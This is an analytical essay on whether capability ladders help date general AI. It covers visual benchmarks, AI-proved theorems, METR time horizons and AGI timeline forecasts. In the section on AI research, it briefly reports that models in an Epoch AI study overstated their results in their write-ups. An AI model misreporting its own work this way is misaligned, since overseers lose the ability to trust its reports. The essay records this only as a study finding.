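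Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because most questions included an image. There were 316 questions with an image and 228 with only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), so 58% of the errors would have involved images if every question were equally hard. On average, a question with an image produced about twice as many errors as one without. The most common problems were judging positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and counting objects (23%). Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

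The exam can't measure how often AI misperceives things in general, because a question qualified only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four tries. It also doesn't show that people see better than the best models. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, which is below Astra's single-try score.

People do far better than current models on some other visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions, including counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% overall and zero on 11 of the 17 types of task, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% overall. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger set of questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

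These results are a problem for the sorting claim even at the lowest level, perception, because it includes both tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. AI could label photographs about as well as people in 2015, and most of the best models can now tell which mugs are steaming, but they can't reliably count regions in a drawing.

### How the pass mark changes the answer

The coefficient of reproducibility can measure how closely current models fit a cumulative scale, and the usual benchmark is 0.90. But somebody has to decide what counts as passing each level, and that decision can determine the result.

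Powell's 2024 ladder put language modelling at level 4 and reasoning at level 7. If a model passes a level by scoring above average on that factor, then 17 of Burnell's 29 models pass language modelling, 6 pass reasoning, and only one passes reasoning without passing language modelling. With one exception in 58 results, the coefficient is 1 − 1/58 ≈ 0.98, which looks like excellent support for the ladder.

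However, two models scored so high on reasoning that they raised the average above most of the others' scores. If the top 14 models on each factor pass instead, four models pass reasoning but not language modelling, and another four do the reverse. The coefficient is then 0.93 whether the levels are in Powell's order or swapped, so the apparent order came from making the pass mark for reasoning harder to reach.

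For current systems, take GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, and the four operations in the order state estimation, prediction, optimisation and idea generation. The pass marks are:

- **State estimation:** passing a given share of the families in Humanity's First Exam. Astra passed 92.4%, Carbon 80.5% and Fable 73.7%.
- **Idea generation:** the system, or another model from the same developer, has proved a theorem that nobody had proved before. All three pass.
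- **Prediction and optimisation:** matching human experts across many domains. Separate results for these three systems are lacking, so assume that all three pass. This is the most favourable assumption for the ladder, because no other combination of passes and failures would produce fewer errors.

By Guttman's way of counting, a system that fails only state estimation has one error.

| Share of families needed to pass state estimation | Systems that fail | Errors in 12 entries | Coefficient |
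|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | Fable | 1 | 0.92 |
| 90% | Fable, Carbon | 2 | 0.83 |
| 95% | All three | 3 | 0.75 |

The ladder therefore meets the benchmark at 80% but not at 90%. Even at 80%, the result is no better than guessing the most common answer for each operation, which also gets 11 of the 12 entries right. The coefficient of scalability, which corrects for this, is zero.

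Whether a model passes depends as much on the test as on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 95%, Astra and Carbon both fail when they have to be consistent but would pass on single tries. Every model that took *An Exam for Active Observers* would have failed it even with a pass mark of 20%.

Moving state estimation from the bottom of the ladder to the top would remove all the errors at every pass mark in the table. Three systems are far too few to establish that order, especially since we filled in two operations by assumption, but they fit it at least as well as the usual one.

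## Whether machine-generated ideas signal general capability

All three systems in the last table passed the idea generation level because their developers' models had proved new theorems. Proving a new theorem may be too low a bar for a level that most ladders put near the top. A theorem can come from combining known results or from a new way of thinking, which are very different achievements.

### Kinds of new idea

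The philosopher Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within accepted rules, such as a strong chess opening that nobody has played. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that would have made no sense before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other geometries that were just as consistent.

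In Boden's terms, an engineer who finds a cheaper schedule for a power grid is exploring. The first person to suggest paying customers to use less power made a small transformation by dropping the rule that supply has to follow demand. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to whoever has them, as Goldbach's conjecture was to Lenat's program AM.

The difference between exploring and transforming depends on how we define the set of rules. Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transforming a set of rules is the same as exploring a larger space of possible sets of rules. Powell's reliance on a list of options has the same weakness.

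Demis Hassabis uses his own three grades for machine-generated ideas. Interpolation means averaging examples, as when a system that has seen a million pictures of cats draws another cat. Extrapolation means going beyond the examples. He cites a move that experts at first thought was a mistake, played by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Invention would mean coming up with a game as good as Go.

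He has also proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew before Einstein's general theory of relativity would come up with the theory. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he suggested stopping the training data at 1900. In February 2026 he suggested 1911, and described this as a true test of general AI.

Those eleven years matter a lot because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time in a single geometry. A model with data up to 1911 would have all three to build on. Asking it to make gravity consistent with special relativity also gives it the question, and finding that question was part of Einstein's achievement. A failure would be hard to interpret, because current models learn from far more text than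 exists from before 1911.

### A problem about points in a plane

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if you place n points in a plane. This was the first famous problem that AI solved on its own. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance. In a large grid, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5, since 5² = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². If we shrink the grid until 5 becomes 1, we get about 6n pairs. Some longer distances occur in even more directions, and choosing the best one for each grid gives about

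n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent gets closer to 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor n^0.014 doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, so the improvement can't be shown in a drawing.

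People chose the problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI ran the model on to see whether it could contribute to research. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. These nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a shorter version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation took two older results as given.

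Points on a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model's main idea was to keep the primes fixed and move through a sequence of ever larger number systems. Sawin explains that specialists had little reason to try this, because applying Erdős's method in any one of these systems gives the same bound he got, and so nothing suggests that changing systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of using larger and larger systems but found them "very scary" to work with.

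In Boden's terms, this looks mostly combinational, because the model applied existing number theory to a question about geometry. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and notes that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar is more impressed, and thinks it shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out.

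Timothy Gowers suggests a way to make the disagreement more precise. He asks how many hints an expert would need to find a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

The first term accounts for the fact that an expert with no hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. There are about a thousand sequences of ten bits and about a billion of thirty. The hint "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit, but it was worth more here because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses, admitting that he is speculating, that the list of hints for this proof would be fairly short and that a related theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a much longer one. He also expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

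This one success is limited evidence of general capability. Daniel Litt points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them. A model that solves one problem in 200 is useful, but it is not like a mathematician who could have solved any of them. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that the result leaves out the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She believes a group like the nine could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if somebody had asked them to, but nobody had a reason to ask.

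### The Riemann hypothesis and invariant subspaces

Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a much better answer to the worry that AI succeeds only on problems that happen to suit it. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately we can estimate how many primes lie below a given number. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who notes that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

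The proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. In August 2026 someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of the relevant zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November after months of work together.

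In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, it proposed chaining a known construction √X times for a sum of length X, or a thousand times if X is a million. Alpöge expected that proposal alone to astonish mathematicians. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. The failed attempt in August is consistent with that, though it came before the new ideas Alpöge built on.

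Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

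Mathematicians don't yet know what the new idea is. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In March, Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Boden would call a new type of mathematics transformational and a new connection combinational. Mathematicians can't tell which one the proof contains until they have worked through it.

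In December Claude settled another old question, the invariant subspace problem. When you rotate a ball, its axis stays in place, so the axis is a smaller space that the rotation maps into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operation on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) has a closed subspace like this, other than the whole space and the single point zero. Claude constructed an operation that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

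Mathematicians had posed this question decades earlier, so again the model answered a question that people already cared about. But the paper is only five pages long, while written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Specialists should therefore be able to judge much sooner how original the counterexample is.

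### Research on AI itself

Models have done much worse at inventing methods for training AI. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

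Epoch AI then tried two newer models that already had information about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that a shortage of ideas was not the whole problem.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from human projects that were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers behind the original projects judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two projects are a small sample, but the outcome shows that an agent can run a whole project and still not produce research that experts accept.

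Ideas can also look better before anyone tries them than they do afterwards. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language processing to write research ideas and had a language model write others on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the model's as more novel, at an average of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the specialists'. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

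In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending more than 100 hours on each. When reviewers read the resulting papers, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The model dates from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date. The method is still good, because ratings of untested ideas would have given the wrong answer.

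### Why theorems came first

The most common explanation is that proofs are quick to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists an independent program that checked the full proof in about 28 minutes, whereas a person needed weeks to test one of Si and colleagues' ideas.

Cheap tests let a system try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good. Finding a good one costs about $100 if each test costs 10 cents, but about $500,000 if each test is a $500 training run. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches this way. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched the best known solution for 36.

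But OpenAI did not search like this for the unit-distance disproof, which the model wrote in one go. Checks may have helped during the model's training. Mathematical arguments also have the advantage that you can find many of their mistakes by thinking about them, whereas you have to run an experiment to learn reliably whether a new training method works.

Mathematical problems are unusually well posed, as people often note, but that alone can't explain why models do well on them. Epoch AI's task was also well posed, with a clear goal and a numerical measure of success, and the models still failed. The cost of experiments and the difficulty of carrying out a method well explain that failure better.

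Another possible explanation is that AI lacks judgment about which questions to ask, but comparing the cases shows that they provide little evidence either way.

| Task | Who set the question | How to test an attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős | Read or formalise the proof | Solved by AI alone |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Run proof checkers | Solved with a mathematician |
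| Invariant subspaces | Mathematicians | Read or formalise the proof | Solved |
| A better training method | Epoch AI | Train models | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Unpublished AI research | The original researchers | Run experiments, then ask experts | Both results rejected |

People chose the question in every case, so who chose it can't explain why AI succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Si and colleagues gave their model somewhat more freedom but still chose the topics.

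A model has to choose which approaches to try, and OpenAI's model chose well. Shankar found that most of its written reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed there wasn't one. That choice could reflect good judgment or just a habit of trying constructions. To find out, researchers would need to see how the model divides its effort on conjectures that turn out to be true.

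### Has AI reached the level?

If idea generation means proposing a method outside the set the system was given, AI has done it. Nobody gave OpenAI's model the plan of moving through larger number systems. The disproof also fits Powell's 2024 description of creativity. On this reading, idea generation arrived without general AI, which fits Williams's view that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The strongest models still make mistakes on simple pictures and need human help with long tasks.

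Others would say that AI has reached only a restricted version, in which people supply the problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defended this view in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. There are infinitely many true mathematical statements, and Ord thinks it isn't clear that AI can pick out the interesting ones. He also said that AI can't create new theories. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people can't work out what they need to know without understanding the subject. If that is also true of machines, a system that proves theorems without understanding them will choose its questions badly.

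It would be unfair to apply this standard only to machines. Most mathematicians work on questions that other people posed, and very few start a new field. A person who solved the unit-distance problem would count as creative. But choosing questions is part of research, and proving a given statement doesn't test it. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be very good at asking interesting questions and building theories, which differs from what Ord expects.

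Researchers could test this by asking AI systems and mathematicians to propose new questions, hiding who wrote which, and checking a few years later which ones had led to useful work. If the AI systems' questions did as well as the mathematicians', the claim that AI has only a restricted ability would be wrong. Researchers could also run Hassabis's test twice, once asking the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity and once asking it only to find and solve the most important problem in physics. If the model succeeded only when given the question, that would support Ord's view.

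Cheap experiments would help to explain models' failures in AI research. If models matched human researchers at inventing training methods for tiny networks, where a test costs a few cents, but not for large ones, the obstacle would likely be cost. If they did badly even when tests were nearly free, the problem would more likely be their ideas or how they carried them out. In either case, developers would have to publish failures along with successes, as Wood's objection implies.

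## Whether reaching a level helps to date general AI

Anyone who believes the timing claim should be able to use a set of levels to estimate a date for general AI. This is easiest to try with OpenAI's levels. ChatGPT, a Level 1 system, came out in November 2022. Altman put the beginning of Level 2 in September 2024 and wrote in June 2025 that agents, which are Level 3, had arrived. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, which counts as Level 4. The gaps between levels are 22, 9 and 11 months, and their average of 14 months would put Level 5 in July 2027. Leaving out the first gap would put it in March 2027.

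Three gaps are very little data, and nobody has shown that the steps between levels are equal. The dates are also open to dispute. If OpenAI's agents haven't reached Level 3, because they still need help with long tasks, only one gap remains. Forecasters mostly prefer measures that give a data point for every new model.

### Time horizons

The best known of these measures comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

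ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.7, the agent has about an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour task.

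The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes about half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI can work by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each.

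METR's latest figures, published in November, show the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR needed new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. For example, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

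### Extrapolating to a month of work

A work month is about 167 hours. To get there from 27 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 times

and 2.6 doublings at 3.6 months each take about nine and a half months. Counting from METR's November report, that is early September 2027.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has been getting shorter. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. The starting point is also uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a news report that recent models can finish tasks of about a work week, which would be closer to 40 hours than 27.

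| Doubling time | Starting horizon | Months to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 40 hours | 7.4 | July 2027 |
| 135 days | 27 hours | 11.7 | November 2027 |
| 210 days | 27 hours | 18.1 | May 2028 |

These are dates by which a model might complete half of a set of month-long tasks, not dates for general AI. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR also says its task times are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need. So a model that completed half of them might still be unable to do a month of an experienced engineer's work.

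Extrapolation has had one reasonable success. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Cotra made the forecast mostly by extending the trend and adjusting it slightly upwards. By March, Cotra thought it was much too conservative, but in November the longest horizon was 27 hours. The forecast looks good, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed in between.

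### Milestones by time and by speed-up

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a definition of general AI in 2023 that also uses human working time. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-month AGI, for example, would have to beat most experts who had a month for each task. This definition is much more demanding than METR's measure because it covers most cognitive tasks and requires the AI to do better than the experts, so a 27-hour horizon in software doesn't make a model a 27-hour AGI.

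Ngo says a one-month AGI would have to do things such as found a startup, write a new operating system and make scientific discoveries. Like the ladders, this puts new discoveries near the top, but it does so because they take people a long time. OpenAI's model later wrote its disproof of Erdős's conjecture in a single attempt, while agents still needed help with tasks that take people four to eight hours. The time a task takes people is therefore an imperfect guide to the order in which AI will master tasks, and so is the operation the task involves.

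Greenblatt has proposed levels defined by how much AI speeds up AI research. At a speed-up of 3, a company would make three months of progress in one month. The idea is that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, other abilities may follow quickly, so this ability is the most important one to track.

Anthropic has a similar threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

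### What moved the AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by which people AI could replace. At the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. At the next milestone, AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by general AI.

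Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They all now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the member who expected the first milestone soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

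Their biggest reason was a study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

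They then tried several methods of turning the estimate into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

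These methods aren't independent, because nearly all of them rely on data from the same company over the same few months. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. The difference matters for dating general AI because an automated researcher might arrive in 2027 and then take either months or years to produce an AI that can do everything else.

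### Do forecasters use operations?

| Measure | What a higher value means |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Completes tasks that take people longer |
| t-AGI | Beats experts who have more time |
| Greenblatt's levels | Speeds up AI research more |
| AI Futures milestones | Could replace more, or better, people |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores higher across many benchmarks |

None of these measures has a level for state estimation, prediction, optimisation or idea generation. The closest operation in the AI Futures forecast is research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. It overlaps with idea generation, but the forecasters treat it as a matter of degree, comparing AI with the median researcher and then with better ones, rather than as a level that AI has or hasn't reached.

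The forecasters have also changed measures when they found a better one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had been using time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they explained that it was unclear how long a horizon this would require, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Setting a threshold is even harder for levels based on kinds of task. A forecaster who uses "idea generation" has to decide how good the ideas must be, and in which fields, to show that general AI is near.

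### Measures without equal steps

The researcher Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that nobody has a good scale for AI capability. He thinks neither time horizons nor the Epoch Capabilities Index has equal steps, so neither can show whether AI is improving steadily or speeding up.

He argues against time horizons on the grounds that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder. You can multiply 7 by 8 in a second, but you might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. A steady improvement in ability would therefore look like exponential growth in the time horizon. Treating hours as the true scale would give silly results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12, so the step between them would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

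The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks, has a different weakness. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a score of 88% puts a model 2 units above the benchmark and a score of 27% puts it 1 unit below, so the two models are 3 units apart. But the 3 comes from the formula. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well and give a different gap. Lewis thinks this choice makes little difference to the overall picture. He is more worried by the assumption that the same curve suits every benchmark, and by the fact that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day.

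Both measures show AI progress speeding up in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason in steps. Around the same time, researchers introduced many tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, on which those models did especially well. Lewis suggests that both measures may have sped up partly because the tests changed, rather than because AI improved faster. Epoch AI notes that its own evidence of an acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

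### How much this matters for a date

Lewis's objection weakens the extrapolation above less than it might seem to, because the scale affects only which line we extend. A model first reaches 167 hours on the same day whether we plot hours, their logarithm, or anything else that rises with them. If the horizon doubled from 13.5 to 27 hours over the past 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months if it kept doubling at that rate, but in about 37 months if it gained 13.5 hours every 3.6 months. METR compared the two kinds of line on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fit much better, which is a reason to use it even without believing that hours measure true capability.

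*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a statistical reanalysis of METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This confirms that multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. But outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of task length, and the paper doesn't dispute the exponential trend.

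ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human times. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would shift the September 2027 date by less than a month. The horizons were less reliable. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. The analysis could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

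The objection weakens claims about speed much more. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "twice as fast" at Anthropic refers partly to gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a point on the index is easier to gain now than it was in 2024, some of the doubling is an artefact, and the speed-up due to AI is less than 1.7. Unlike the work-month calculation, the AI Futures forecast therefore depends on the index's steps being equal. METR had other evidence, but most of it is redacted.

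### Uneven abilities

A more serious problem for estimating when general AI will arrive is that the trend in software may not apply to other work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, but it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. If such trends hold everywhere, AI will reach the same horizons in its weaker fields, only later. A field where horizons are a thousand times shorter than in software would be ten doublings behind, or three years at 3.6 months per doubling.

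Ramez Naam doubts that real work is keeping pace with benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay would correct for it.

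Some abilities don't have a trend to extrapolate yet. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

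### What a ladder could still add

Given these results, the ladder's best remaining use is to show which necessary abilities AI still lacks. A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't reveal that the same models can't design a useful test, but a ladder with a level for proposing good research questions would reveal this. If general AI needs several abilities, it arrives only when AI acquires the last of them. Suppose AI can do month-long software tasks in 2027 but doesn't acquire good judgment until 2032. A forecaster who tracked only the time horizon would date general AI five years too early, and could avoid this error by also tracking judgment.

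But an ability profile can show which ability is missing just as well, without ranking them. The ranking helps only if we can predict which ability will come last, and ladders have a poor record on that. Current models can prove new theorems but can't reliably count the regions in a drawing, so the last ability to arrive might be one that a ladder puts at the bottom. As Erdil warns, it might also be one that nobody has listed. The AI Futures forecasters already track research taste, so a ladder would have to add more than the point that judgment matters.

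### A fair test

An experiment could test whether a ladder improves forecasts. The ladder's supporters would first have to publish the levels, the test for each level and the pass marks, and have somebody independent keep the test questions private. They would need to fix the pass marks early, because moving the mark for state estimation from 70% to 95% changed whether three current models fit a ladder perfectly or very poorly. To make a claim about timing, they would then have to predict a range for the gap between levels, for instance that idea generation will come between 6 and 24 months after expert-level optimisation across many fields.

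Next, an organiser would randomly assign experienced forecasters to three groups. All three would see the usual evidence, such as time horizons, benchmark results and companies' revenue. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the ladder and which levels AI had passed, and the third would also see the same test results as an unordered list. The third group is needed because the ladder might help forecasters only by supplying extra test results, not by ordering them.

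General AI arrives at most once, so the groups would have to forecast many nearer events, such as when a model will first meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, or when METR's staff will first find an AI-designed test useful. The scoring could follow Metaculus's comparison of bots and professionals, with the ladder group in place of the bots. The spring season of that comparison used 99 questions and estimated the average difference to within about 4 points, so a test of that size could detect only a large benefit.

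The test would probably need more questions than that, or several rounds. Forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together, because nearly everything arrives early in an unexpectedly fast year. A ladder that only made people more optimistic would improve their forecasts in a fast year and worsen them in a slow one. Questions about which of two abilities will arrive first would help, because general optimism gives no advantage on them.

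None of the forecasters discussed here has run this test. The closest is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which checks numerical predictions that the AI Futures Project had published in advance. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75% as more data came in. This is a fair way to check whether a forecast was too fast. But the study had no comparison group, and the scenario's milestones weren't based on operations, so it can't show whether knowing an AI's level would have improved anyone's forecast.
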